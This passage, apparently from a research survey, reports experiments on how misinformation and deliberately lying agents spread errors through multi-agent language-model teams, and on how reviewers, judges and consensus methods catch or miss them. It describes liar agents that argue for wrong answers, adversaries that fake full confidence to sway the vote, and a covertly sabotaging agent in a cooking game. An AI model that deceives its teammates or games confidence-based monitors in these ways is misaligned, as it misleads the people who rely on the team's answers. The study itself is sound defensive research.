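| GLM-4.7, Complex Web Questions | +0.7 | +19.4 | +17.7 |
| GLM-4.7, ETHICS | −7.3 | +21.1 | +24.0 |
| GLM-4.7, WinoGrande | −2.4 | +14.2 | +5.5 |
| GPT-OSS, Complex Web Questions | 0.0 | +13.3 | +11.2 |
| GPT-OSS, ETHICS | −11.7 | +14.0 | +12.9 |
| GPT-OSS, WinoGrande | −5.8 | +12.0 | +9.8 |

With one misinformed member, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and it was significantly worse in five of the nine cases. With two or three misinformed members, debate was usually better, by up to 24 points. Without any misinformation, the two methods were about equally accurate. *Debate or Vote* (2025) likewise found that voting matched debate in most cases across seven tests, with teams of five agents and no planted errors. Debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per question, compared with 900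 to 4,800 for the vote.

A simple model explains why the sign changes. Suppose three agents discuss a question and all end up adopting the answer of one member chosen at random. If two of them are right at the start, the team ends up right two times in three, whereas an initial vote would always have chosen the right answer. If only one is right at the start, the team ends up right one time in three, whereas a vote would never have chosen the right answer. The expected share of correct agents stays the same in both cases, but convergence lowers the team's accuracy in the first and raises it in the second.

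Researchers disagree about whether debate improves on agents' initial answers. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), Hu and colleagues proved that debate can beat the initial majority under certain conditions. In Choi and colleagues' model, agents update their beliefs by counting their neighbours' answers, and debate does not systematically raise expected correctness.

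The debates with one misinformed member fit the model by Choi and colleagues quite well. On ETHICS, the share of misinformed agents holding the wrong answer fell from 53–64% in the first turn to 31–47% in the third, depending on the language model. Among the uninformed agents, it rose from 16% to 26–31%. At the midpoints of these ranges, about 30% of all agents were wrong at the start and 32% at the end. The two groups' answers became more alike but no more accurate overall.

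Convergence can't explain all of the gain when every member is misinformed. A team that converges on a random member's answer should be about as accurate as a single misinformed agent, but GLM-4.7 reached 44.2% on ETHICS in debate and only 23.0% in single answers sampled with the prompt used in the vote.

The agents may have corrected each other, but the prompts also differed. The vote prompt ended with the passage, directly after the question, while the debate prompt included it in the description of the agent's role, where it may have had less influence. Repeating the vote with the passage in the role description would show how much of the gain comes from talking.

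Even the improved results were poor, with a debate among three misinformed agents 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single uninformed answer. In teams of five on WinoGrande, accuracy declined gradually as the number of misinformed members rose. For Llama-3.3, it fell from 84.7% with none to 76.0% with one, 65.0% with two, 62.3% with three, 52.5% with four and 49.7% with five. Uninformed majorities won mostly by outvoting the misinformed members. Only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one.

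The way the team decides also affects its accuracy. If the last speaker's answer becomes the team's answer, a single misinformed agent in a team of three will speak last, and so decide, in a third of the debates. On ETHICS, this rule was 7 to 13 points less accurate than a vote when one member was misinformed. When all three were misinformed, it was as accurate as a vote or up to 9 points more accurate.

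### How the false answer spreads

Becker and colleagues define the adoption rate as the chance that an uninformed agent that disagrees with another agent in one turn switches to that agent's answer in the next. They compare the adoption rate for the misinformed agent's answers with the rate for the answers of an uninformed teammate that also disagrees.

The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than an uninformed dissenter. Between the first and second turns, the other agents adopted the misinformed agent's wrong answer in 10% to 32% of cases, and an uninformed dissenter's answer in 26% to 71%. The rates differ partly because an uninformed dissenter is usually right. Between the second and third turns, they did not clearly differ.

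The false answer spread because the misinformed agent disagreed with its uninformed teammates more often than they disagreed with each other. In the GPT-OSS debates on WinoGrande, it disagreed with 71% of them, and 28% of those then adopted its answer. With two such teammates, that makes 2 × 0.71 × 0.28, or about 0.4 switches per debate. An uninformed agent disagreed with its one uninformed teammate only 7% of the time. The teammate then adopted its answer in 71% of those cases, which makes 0.05 switches per debate. Part of the gap arises because the misinformed agent has two uninformed teammates, while an uninformed agent has one.

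The other agents were also more likely to adopt the misinformed agent's answer when it spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%). One likely reason is that agents that disagree with the first speaker have already read and rejected its answer, while those that disagree with the last speaker have not yet seen its answer.

In a separate set of debates, the misinformed agent always spoke last. On Complex Web Questions, Llama-3.3 agents adopted its answer 60 percentage points more often than they adopted an uninformed dissenter's. An experimenter who used only this speaking order could easily mistake the advantage of speaking last for persuasiveness.

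True information also spread. On WinoGrande, giving one agent a relevant true passage raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, and misinforming one agent lowered it by a similar amount, 4 to 6 points. The gain was 48% to 81% of the gain from giving the passage to all three agents, while the loss was only 25% to 28% of the loss from misinforming all three. The percentage was higher for true passages because they had less room to help, as the agents already answered most of these questions correctly.

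### Why false testimony did better in the turnip stories

These low adoption rates are not directly comparable with the seemingly conflicting results of Yan and colleagues, whose agents adopted the false testimony far more often than the true testimony. Becker and colleagues count agents that change their minds after disagreeing, while Yan and colleagues count statements that endorse a location. An agent that believed the false testimony from the start and repeated it in three rounds would add nothing to the first count and three to the second.

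Another difference is that the agents in the MINT debates could often answer the question without help, so they had a basis for rejecting a false claim. The agents in the turnip stories had to rely on each other's reports. Their situation resembles the Hidden Profile tasks in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), where no agent can identify the correct option from its own information, although a single agent with all the facts can.

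Lack of knowledge alone may not make agents adopt false answers more often, though. Uninformed agents did worst on Complex Web Questions, yet they did not adopt false answers there more often than on the other tests. The lie about the turnip also fitted everything the honest witnesses had seen, whereas a passage in MINT had to support a wrong answer but did not have to agree with other evidence.

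Finally, every agent in the turnip stories read the false testimony directly, whereas the uninformed agents in MINT debates saw only their teammate's answer and arguments. Yu and colleagues found that errors do much more damage when all agents are exposed to them. The liar's persistence seems a less likely explanation, because the false testimony remained harmful after the liar had left.

Researchers could separate these explanations by running the MINT debates with questions about invented people and places, which no agent would know anything about. They could then vary whether the false passage fits the other evidence and whether one agent or all of them read it.

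### A warning and a verifier

Becker and colleagues also tested a one-sentence warning that "any extra information provided to participants may be unreliable or incorrect" and that agents should check it against their own knowledge and the task. Every agent received the warning, whether or not it had a passage.

When all three agents were misinformed, the warning raised the accuracy of debates that ended in a vote by 4 to 18 points, and the gain was statistically clear in eight of the nine combinations of model and test. When the last speaker decided the answer, the gain reached 28 points. The warning did not restore normal performance, however. GPT-OSS teams on WinoGrande rose from 47.5% to 65.0%, compared with 85.2% when no agent had a passage. With only one misinformed agent, the warning helped mainly on WinoGrande, where accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points.

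A warning could also make agents distrust true information. In debates that ended in a vote, adding the warning changed accuracy by between −6 and +3 points when the passage was true or absent. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the samples were too small to rule out a moderate drop. When the last speaker decided the answer, GLM-4.7's accuracy on WinoGrande without any passage fell by 7 points, more than the margin of error.

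The warning may have done so little harm because it was about information rather than teammates. Berdoz and colleagues found that mentioning possible traitors made honest agents less likely to reach agreement.

The verifier was an extra agent that read the finished discussion, listed every claim that the question did not support, and commented on how plausible each was. The other agents then gave their final answers and voted. The verifier changed 2% to 25% of the final answers but never clearly improved accuracy. On ETHICS, it lowered accuracy by 7 points for Llama-3.3 teams and 8 points for GLM-4.7 teams.

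Becker and colleagues attribute the failure to timing, since the agents had already settled on their solutions. The verifier's instructions may also have contributed, because they required it to list claims that went beyond the text of the question, which include true background knowledge as well as false claims. The experiment covered only teams with one misinformed member, so it does not show whether a verifier could help teams whose members had all read the false passage, where the warning worked best.

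## When reviewers and teammates catch errors, and when they repair them

The verifier in Becker and colleagues' debates listed doubtful claims, but the teams' answers did not improve. Usually, an agent must notice that something is wrong and find out what it is before the team can produce a correct result. Suppose the tester in the temperature example notices an error when it runs the coder's function on the list 10, 12, 11, 15 and gets 1 instead of 2. It finds the cause when it sees that the loop starts at item 2, and the team repairs the error when the coder corrects that line and the judge delivers the new version.

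The share of errors a team repairs is the product of its success rates at each step. If the tester notices 90% of errors and finds the cause of 70% of those, and the coder correctly fixes 80% of the errors reported to it with a cause, the team repairs 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%. A team can also repair an error without finding its cause, for instance when the coder rewrites the whole function.

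*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents detected the fault in a third of 95 published failures of agent teams, but never removed it. The sample exaggerates how rarely agents repair the errors they detect, because a team that fully repaired its error would probably have succeeded and so would not be in the sample.

### Planted errors in scientific papers

A reviewer that works alone is the simplest test of the first two steps. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. They made three faulty copies of each paper and put four errors in each copy, one of each type. Across the three copies, each type appeared once at each level of severity. These are examples:

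| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | A slightly wrong value from the cited paper | The wrong method attributed to it | Its conclusion reversed |
| Numbers | Abstract and main text differ in the second decimal | Two digits swapped | Percentages that add up to more than 100 |
| Mathematics | Wrong sign on a minor term | Wrong operator | Incompatible units |
| General | A typing error | Methods and results disagree | Abstract contradicts the main text |

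Twelve reviewing systems read the papers, and a panel of three language models from different companies decided which planted errors each review pointed out. A human checked the panel's decisions for only one paper.

The three strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. They were GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, both with long instructions, and Skepthical, a team of specialised agents that Zubeldia and colleagues built. The two weakest, small open-weight models trained to review papers, caught under 5% of even the blatant errors. On different material, a small model that Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained in *ProReviewer* to log claims and open questions as it reads caught 27% of planted logical errors, compared with 21% for the best competing system.

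Detailed instructions helped some models catch many more errors. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to request a referee's report from three models that have since been replaced by newer ones, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Instructions of 978 lines raised Claude to 53.3% and Gemini to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's rate. The same instructions raised the rate for Claude Code, which gives Opus 4.7 tools for running programs and downloading papers, from 28.8% to 61.0%. Claude Code only read each paper and replied when given the short prompt, but with the long one it also wrote and ran 21 scripts to check calculations. Huang and colleagues' Challenger had a similar effect on teams.

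Citation errors were especially hard to catch in astrophysics, because a paper's own text rarely shows that it misquotes another paper. Skepthical always fetches the cited papers, and it caught 46.7% of these errors, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers but never did. In machine learning, Skepthical caught 53.3%, but three systems that did not fetch the papers caught 58% to 60%, probably because the models had already learned much of that literature.

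The systems also reviewed unaltered copies, because a reviewer that objects to everything would catch many errors too. For most systems, under 10% of the objections to these copies were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning among the more capable systems. An author who acted on all the mathematical objections would introduce errors into correct equations. The 30% and 67% figures are uncertain, because Skepthical's own mathematics module was used to determine which objections were false.

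### Planted errors in clinical work

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested language-model judges on the work of agents that look up laboratory results and order drugs or tests in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri collected 193 correct sequences of actions and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory check. Six open-weight models judged all of them.

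Ghafouri scored each judge by the share of faulty sequences it flagged minus the share of their correct originals it flagged, so that judges gained nothing by flagging everything. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that cannot tell the two apart scores 0. Judges that saw only the agent's final answer scored about 0 and flagged more than half of the correct sequences. Many errors leave the final answer unchanged, so these judges could not detect them. Judges that saw the whole sequence averaged 0.75. Showing judges the record system's responses as well as the agent's requests raised the score by 0.39 over the requests alone, more than any other addition.

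Adding the agent's own reasoning did not raise the overall score, and it lowered the score for misreported laboratory values by 0.18. This may be because the false value can also appear in the reasoning, where it looks like confirmation.

Ghafouri then compared the judges with a rule-based checker, an ordinary program that tests the actions against fixed rules and the full patient record. These are the percentages of errors that each caught:

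| Error | Checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100 | 100 |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong unit | 30 | 100 |
| Laboratory result ignored | 100 | 85 |
| Laboratory check skipped | 100 | 95 |
| Laboratory value misreported | 70 | 35 |
| Order reported but never placed | 100 | 90 |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 0 | 100 |
| All errors | 71 | 87 |

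Together, the judge and the checker caught 97% of the errors. For every kind of error except misreported values, at least one of the two caught every case, so any errors both missed must have been misreported values. Adding more judges helped less than adding the checker. The six judges combined scored about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best single judge. The gain was small because the judges largely missed the same errors, which limits how much voting can help.

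The 97% does not measure how many false alarms the combination would raise. Ghafouri had used the checker to select the correct sequences, so the checker could not flag any of them. False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be right if 1% of sequences were faulty, compared with 63% if 5% were faulty.

Some judges also noticed an error and let it pass. In nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge acknowledged in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the record.

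### What a lone reviewer's score says about a team

These tests measure whether a model can find an error when it has the evidence and is told to look. They do not measure repair, because nobody rewrites the paper or corrects the drug order afterwards.

An agent in a team often has its own task and may not have been told to check anyone's work. The sender can also answer criticism with a false assurance, as Huang and colleagues' faulty coder did. Zubeldia and Ghafouri chose their errors without regard to the reviewer, but a planted liar might take the reviewer into account. Teammates can also question the sender, run the code or solve the problem another way. A reviewer that catches 70% of errors when working alone may therefore do better or worse in a team.

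### A misbehaving cook

Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, tracked all three steps in a cooking game. Four agents running on GPT-5.4-mini had three minutes to make as many soups as possible. Two brought onions and tomatoes to the cutting boards, one moved the slices to the pots, and one cooked and served. They could chat, but the game kept running while they did.

Player 2, the agent that carried tomatoes, had hidden instructions in most episodes. One version promised to do one task and then did another, a second took over its teammates' tasks, and a third left half-finished food on out-of-the-way tables. Heo and colleagues adjusted the instructions so that these three versions misbehaved at about the same rate. They ran 720 episodes, with three kitchen layouts, four versions of Player 2 (including a cooperative one) and two sets of instructions for its teammates.

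These are the results with the milder set, which told the teammates to point out bottlenecks and ask the responsible player to deal with them:

| Player 2 | Violation rate | Average soups | Actions before a teammate spoke up | Episodes in which a teammate blamed Player 2 | Episodes in which one message blamed Player 2 and described the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 6.5% | 7.4 | | | |
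| Breaks promises | 30.3% | 6.0 | 47 | 90% | 61% |
| Takes over tasks | 32.0% | 6.3 | 42 | 88% | 54% |
| Misplaces food | 31.2% | 4.7 | 77 | 97% | 31% |

Misplacing food reduced output by 2.7 soups, about twice as much as either of the other behaviours, although the violation rates were almost equal. It was also the only behaviour that clearly lowered output in all three layouts. But each rate is a share of the actions relevant to that behaviour, so equal rates can reflect different numbers of bad actions.

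Teammates blamed Player 2 most often when it misplaced food, but they also recovered least in those episodes. A broken promise is easy to diagnose because the promise and the action that contradicts it are close together. Misplaced food causes trouble several steps later, when a slice is missing at the pot. In 64 of the 90 episodes with misplaced food, agents made the same request at least twice without adding new information, for example asking Player 2 again to bring the tomato slice to the board.

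The figures for blame may overstate how well the teams identified the culprit. The chat instructions required any agent that raised a problem to address one player by name, and Player 2's job made it an obvious choice whenever tomatoes ran short. Heo and colleagues do not report how often teammates blamed Player 2 when it was cooperating, so it is unclear how much of the blame it would have received anyway.

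Player 2's instructions prevented chat from changing its actions, so its teammates could recover only by working around it. In nearly half of the corrections in the broken-promise episodes, the speaker did this, taking over a task instead of telling Player 2 what to do.

Heo and colleagues conclude that teams recover when one message both names the culprit and describes the problem. Recovery did go along with such messages across the three behaviours, but misplaced food may be harder both to describe and to work around, which could produce the same pattern. An experimenter could test the explanation by inserting a correct diagnosis into the chat and seeing whether output rises.

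### The cost of suspicion

Under the stricter instructions, teammates had to identify who was causing a problem and give that player a direct order. In teams without a misbehaving member, average output fell from 8.0 soups to 5.0. Agents blamed each other for ordinary delays, and each accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused.

The same stricter instructions raised output from 2.7 soups to 4.8 when Player 2 misplaced food and from 5.0 to 6.5 when it took over tasks. They made no clear difference when it broke promises. If misplaced food were the only threat, the instructions would add 2.1 soups in a team with a member who misplaced food and lose 3.0 in a team without one. They would raise average output only if more than 3.0 / (3.0 + 2.1) = 59% of teams had such a member.

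Even that estimate may overstate the benefit. The comparison uses 30 pairs of episodes for each version of Player 2, and some of its averages for the milder instructions differ from those in the larger set of 90 episodes. In the larger set, teams averaged 4.7 soups when Player 2 misplaced food, so 4.8 would be almost no improvement. Teams in which Player 2 caused no trouble would still make about a third fewer soups, falling from 7.4 to 5.0.

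Checking messages may reduce performance less in teams that take turns, because it does not use up time needed for other work. Huang and colleagues' Challenger and Inspector barely lowered scores when there were no errors.

### Repair by another route

A coding team may be able to avoid an error without diagnosing it. In *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested teams in which a project manager coordinated three coders and an executor ran their program. They gave one coder a false belief relevant to the task, such as that Python removes duplicates from a list with "distinct()" instead of "set()". If the coder used the belief, it made an honest mistake. The researchers planted the belief either by changing the model's weights, which they did in two ways, or by adding the falsehood to its prompt.

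The false belief had almost no effect on the share of HumanEval problems the teams solved. Teams of Qwen 2.5 7B agents solved 71.5% without it and 71.0% to 71.7% with it. Teams of LLaMA 3.1 8B agents solved 30.7% without it and 28.9% to 31.2% with it.

Ju and colleagues attribute this to self-repair, because the teams more often found solutions that did not need the disputed fact. In one case, a coder believed that Python adds an item to a list with "add()" instead of "append()". The team avoided "append()" in three of five attempts, once by writing out a new list at each step, although it had used "append()" in all five attempts when the coder did not hold this belief. A programmer can usually reach the same result in several ways, but the agents in the turnip story had no other way to learn where the object was.

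The evidence for self-repair is fairly weak, however. For the Qwen and InternLM teams, the share of programs that avoided the disputed fact rose by only 1 to 6 percentage points. Two of the three coders still had the correct belief, so many teams may have had little to repair. Agents could also have discarded a nonexistent function after the executor failed to run it.

Ju and colleagues also report that repair collapses when there are too many false beliefs. This table shows what happened to the LLaMA teams as the number rose:

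| False beliefs | Program delivered, weights changed | Problems solved, weights changed | Program delivered, prompt changed | Problems solved, prompt changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 29.9% | 98.8% | 31.2% |
| 5 | 96.7% | 29.2% | 98.3% | 30.5% |
| 10 | 62.4% | 28.4% | 97.4% | 29.1% |

After ten changes to the coder's weights, the teams often delivered no program. But the share of problems they solved barely fell, which suggests that most of the missing programs would have been wrong anyway. Putting ten false beliefs in the prompt did not cause this failure, so the likely cause is damage to the model from repeated weight changes, not a limit on how many falsehoods a team can work around.

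### Why plausible errors escape

An obvious error can prompt a correction because the environment reacts to it. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipped bits in a model's weights led single agents to send badly formed requests to their tools. Depending on the model, 3% to 26% of the affected runs still succeeded. Agents recovered when they saw that a request had not had the intended effect, or when they compared it with the tool's specification. The paper also describes a more conspicuous fault, in which the model repeated one token until it reached its output limit. No agent recovered from this, because the output contained no action and the test software ended the run. A few faults left the agent fluent but made it send a valid request with a wrong number, an error that checking the request's form would not reveal.

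To catch an error of this last kind, a reviewer needs something to compare it with. The off-by-one loop looks normal until someone works out the right count, as does a misreported laboratory value until someone reads the record. A reviewer without independent evidence, like the observers in Yan and colleagues' experiment, can become more cautious but cannot correct the error.

However, an agent with enough evidence to answer correctly can still give a wrong answer after reading a teammate's draft. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave one agent's draft answer to a second agent, along with evidence from which the second could work out the answer. They tested five models as the second agent on database queries and questions about texts. In 2,667 cases, the second agent could find the right answer from the evidence alone. In 297 of these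 (11%), it gave a wrong answer after reading the draft. The rate reached 32% in the worst combination of model and test.

Gong and colleagues examined 82 of the changed answers, and 77 matched the specific wrong answer in the draft, so the agents were not just confused by extra text. When they reversed a draft's conclusion but kept its format and citations, the second agent's accuracy rose or fell depending on whether the new conclusion was correct. Describing the draft as unverified output from a tool made no clear difference, so deference to a teammate does not explain the effect. Letting the second agent answer before it saw the draft did not help either.

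Human readers examined the second agent's written reasoning in 60 cases where it had followed a wrong draft. In almost all of them, the agent had cited the relevant evidence but still adopted the wrong answer. It failed after finding the information it needed, as did Ghafouri's judges that noted a contradiction but declared the sequence safe.

Gong and colleagues then tried three ways of helping the second agent. Telling it exactly where the draft was wrong helped most, a general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place did not help. This suggests that finding the error is often the hardest step. However, the correct locations came from an answer key, which agents in a real team would not have.

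Removing wrong drafts raised accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points on three tests, but removing correct ones lowered it by 21 to 25 points. A filter therefore has to be accurate to be worth using. On the database test, where 61% of the drafts were wrong, at least 66% of the drafts it removed would have to be wrong. On one test of questions about texts, where only 13% of the drafts were wrong, at least 94% of those removed would have to be wrong. As in the cooking game, suspicion does more harm than good when errors are rare.

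### When a report of an error counts as an error

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* also measures how far such miscounting can distort a result. Three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. In some runs the agents exchanged no messages, and in others each agent read everything the others wrote.

The original judge looked for statements that contradicted any of six facts about the trip. By its count, the average share of these facts contradicted rose from 29% without messages to 55% with them. This rise looked like contamination, in which one agent's error spreads to the others, but the new version of the study withdraws that conclusion, which an earlier version had drawn from similar runs.

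Three new judges then labelled the same messages, separating false values that an agent stated as its own from those it attributed to someone else:

| | No messages exchanged | All messages shared |
|---|---|---|
| False value stated as the agent's own | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| False value attributed to another source | 14.8% | 36.9% |
| Total | 27.3% | 47.3% |

The whole increase came from values that agents attributed to another source. The booking agent's teammates reported the wrong city as another source's claim in 49 of their 50 messages and gave the right city in the other. Under the original judge, the team's score got worse because its members were pointing out the error.

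The agents had instructions to flag discrepancies, but the effect persisted in later runs without those instructions. The evidence is less clear on whether sharing messages changes how often agents state false values as their own. In 80 new runs with two new judges, that rate was 5 percentage points lower with sharing if both judges had to agree, but 1.6 points higher if one was enough. No human has yet checked the labels.

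The same problem could distort comparisons between random errors and planted lies. If agents quote one kind of falsehood more often to dispute it, a judge that counts mentions will rate that kind as more contagious. Separating assertions from reports avoids this mistake but does not measure repair, because agents can report the conflict in every message and never agree on a correct itinerary.

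## Defences built for honest errors and tested against liars

A team can also protect itself without locating the error in a message. One way is to include a sentence warning every agent to be more careful, as Becker and colleagues did. Other defences give more weight to agents that report high confidence, agents with good records, or answers that many agents share. All three can be signs of a correct answer when mistakes are honest, but a liar may be able to fake them.

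### Confidence reported by the sender

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* introduces CP-WBFT, a method that weights answers by the agents' confidence. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence from 0 to 1. If an agent reads a message from a more confident one, it adopts the more confident agent's answer. The team then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and considers the number of supporters only in a tie.

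Suppose six agents answer 42 with a confidence of 0.9, and a seventh answers 41 with a confidence of 1.0. If all the agents read each other's messages, the six switch to 41. Even if they did not switch, 41 would win because its average confidence is higher. One agent can therefore decide the result by reporting a high enough confidence.

A second version of CP-WBFT uses a small classifier instead of asking the agent for a number. The classifier is trained on answers already marked right or wrong, and it estimates from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. This estimate is probably harder for an agent to fake, but the team's operator needs access to the internals of every agent's model.

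The researchers tested both versions in teams of seven in which six agents were "malicious", which the abstract of *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* describes as an 85.7% fault rate. When all agents could read each other, the version with reported confidence raised average accuracy from 70% to 90% on school mathematics, but only from 26% to 30% on safety questions. The version with the classifier raised average accuracy from 14% to 100% on both tests.

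However, nobody had told the "malicious" agents to mislead anyone. They were weaker models with the same prompts as the seventh agent, such as six copies of GPT-3.5 alongside one GPT-4o-mini. Nor had anyone told the agents to mislead in the paper's earlier result, in which teams kept consensus with six of seven members "malicious". The agents' average accuracy started at 70%, so the six weaker ones must have been right at least 65% of the time on average.

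Each test also had only ten questions, which the researchers chose because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly. The results therefore show that confidence can help a team find the better of two honest models, but they do not cover deception.

### A liar that claims full confidence

Lee and colleagues tested CP-WBFT with an agent that lies about its confidence. Each team had four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary. The adversary sent stored answers from a weak model and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. It lied only about its confidence, and its wrong answers were a weak model's ordinary mistakes.

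In a fully connected team, where every agent reads every other, this lie defeated the method. On 30 commonsense questions, with GPT-5 as the strong model and GPT-4o as the weak one, CP-WBFT lowered the agents' average accuracy from 69.0% to 14.3%. With the paper's own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, accuracy stayed about the same, at 69.5%.

Self-Anchored Consensus ignores the sender's confidence. Each agent follows these steps:

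1. It answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It reads its neighbours' answers and scores each one itself.
3. Among the answers that scored below its own, it discards the lowest, up to a limit of F.
4. It revises its answer after reading the remaining ones, or keeps it if none is better.

The agent then repeats steps 2 to 4, for six rounds in these experiments. F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours the designer expects any agent to have, and Lee and colleagues set it to three. If an agent gives its own answer 0.8 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, it discards the last three.

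Lee and colleagues prove that if the network has enough links, a reliable agent using this filter never keeps an answer that it scored lower than all the answers from reliable agents. This guarantee depends on the agent's scores rather than on whether the answers are true, so it doesn't cover a false answer that the agent finds convincing.

The next table shows accuracy before and after the agents exchanged messages in fully connected teams. The average includes the adversary, which was almost always wrong, so it could not exceed about 86%:

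| Test and method | All seven agents | Strong agents | Weak agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions, CP-WBFT | 69.0 → 14.3 | 85 → 17 | 72 → 17 |
| 30 commonsense questions, Self-Anchored | 69.5 → 69.5 | 83 → 82 | 77 → 80 |
| 100 mathematics problems, CP-WBFT | 52.7 → 42.3 | 81 → 50 | 23 → 49 |
| 100 mathematics problems, Self-Anchored | 53.7 → 54.1 | 81 → 78 | 26 → 34 |
| Five full commonsense tests, CP-WBFT | 46.7 → 34.7 | 53 → 38 | 50 → 37 |
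| Five full commonsense tests, Self-Anchored | 46.9 → 48.9 | 53 → 56 | 50 → 50 |

On the mathematics problems, the weak agents improved under CP-WBFT and the strong ones declined, as the two groups converged on answers of intermediate quality. On the commonsense questions, both groups declined. The 55-point drop is too large to be due to chance, but 30 questions are too few to measure it precisely. On the five full tests, where smaller open-weight models played both roles, the drop was 12 points.

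Self-Anchored Consensus mostly preserved the strong agents' initial correct answers, which a majority vote might also have done. On a set of competition problems, four GPT-5.6 agents faced three adversaries. All four initially answered every problem correctly, so a majority vote on the seven agents' first answers would have been right every time. After six rounds, the team's majority answer was right on 93.3% of the problems with Self-Anchored Consensus and on 10.0% with CP-WBFT. Self-Anchored Consensus also needs 91 model calls for seven agents, compared with seven for the vote.

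These experiments do not fully separate honest mistakes from deception. Lee and colleagues tested teams on 30 mathematics problems, varying the mix from one adversary and two weak agents to three adversaries and no weak agents. With Self-Anchored Consensus, the honest agents' majority was right on 83% to 93% of the problems in fully connected teams, with no clear trend. They did not test a team with weak agents and no adversary. A test in which the adversary sent the same answers with a weak model's real confidence would show the effect of the lie itself more clearly.

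An honest agent can also claim too much confidence. Stan and Napoletano found that in discussions among three honest agents, the agents stated an average confidence of about 0.83 but were right 73% of the time. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that in their own method, an agent that is too sure of a wrong answer may score its neighbours' correct answers low and discard them.

### Reliability learned from past answers

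In Bayesian Dialectical Argumentation, Stan and Napoletano's method, three agents each propose an answer, then spend two rounds proposing, challenging or conceding. The method ignores the agents' arguments and stated confidence, since a liar can claim any level of confidence. It instead counts which answers each agent supported or rejected, a record that a liar cannot change once its answers are already given.

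The method can estimate how often each agent supports the truth from about 25 questions with known answers. It adjusts this estimate by comparing it with the team's average, then gives the agent a log-odds weight, which is negative if the adjusted estimate is below one half.

In one discussion, the right answer was "True" and two liars argued for "False". The liars had supported the right answer on 21% and 29% of the labelled questions, and the honest agent on 60%. The liars' weights were −0.55 and −0.24, and the honest agent's was +1.12. The honest agent gave in to the liars for one round and then returned to "True". A majority vote chose "False", but the weighted method gave "True" a probability of 89%. Two thirds of the evidence for "True" came from the liars' opposition to it.

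Stan and Napoletano also simulated how accuracy depends on the error rate. A program altered a chosen share of one or two agents' recorded moves on two-option questions, including the labelled ones. No other agent saw the altered moves, so they could not persuade anybody. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Share of moves altered | One agent: majority vote | One agent: learned weights | Two agents: majority vote | Two agents: learned weights |
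|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 73.4 | 75.1 |
| 0.2 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 68.0 | 69.1 |
| 0.4 | 67.1 | 71.7 | 59.6 | 68.4 |
| 0.6 | 64.0 | 75.5 | 48.0 | 69.4 |
| 0.8 | 61.1 | 82.4 | 34.4 | 80.6 |
| 1.0 | 58.1 | 92.3 | 16.3 | 91.5 |

Majority voting gets steadily worse as the error rate rises. With learned weights, accuracy is lowest at rates of 0.2 to 0.4, then recovers and ends well above its starting point. Stan and Napoletano explain that the low point comes where the corrupted agent is right about half the time, because its record then reveals least, whereas the method can reverse the votes of an agent that is reliably wrong. (If two of three votes were always wrong, a majority would never be right, so the 16.3% means that the altered agents did not cast a wrong vote on every question.)

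To test an honest agent near chance, Stan and Napoletano replaced one member with a very small model that supported the right answer 55% of the time. The learned weights gave 70.5% accuracy and the vote gave 68.4%. They conclude that the dip occurs with agents that sometimes mislead but not with honest agents that perform poorly. The comparison is weak evidence, because the learned weights also beat the vote at the bottom of the simulated dip for one agent.

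### Live liars in a discussion

Stan and Napoletano then replaced one or two of the three agents with liars that could influence the discussion. The liars had the right answer and instructions to argue for the most defensible wrong one, support each other and behave like ordinary members. Depending on the test, 87% to 100% of their first proposals were wrong.

The table compares a majority vote with two versions of the method. The simple version learns one reliability for each agent. The detailed version also learns which wrong answers the agent favours when each option is correct:

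| Test | Liars | Majority vote | Simple version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, two options | None | 73.4 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| | One | 57.3 | 79.4 | 81.2 |
| | Two | 36.9 | 73.4 | 89.2 |
| Medical questions, three options | None | 61.9 | 61.4 | 60.4 |
| | One | 44.2 | 60.8 | 74.4 |
| | Two | 20.9 | 47.1 | 84.0 |
| General knowledge, four options | None | 77.0 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| | One | 67.1 | 73.3 | 75.2 |
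| | Two | 43.3 | 69.8 | 72.1 |

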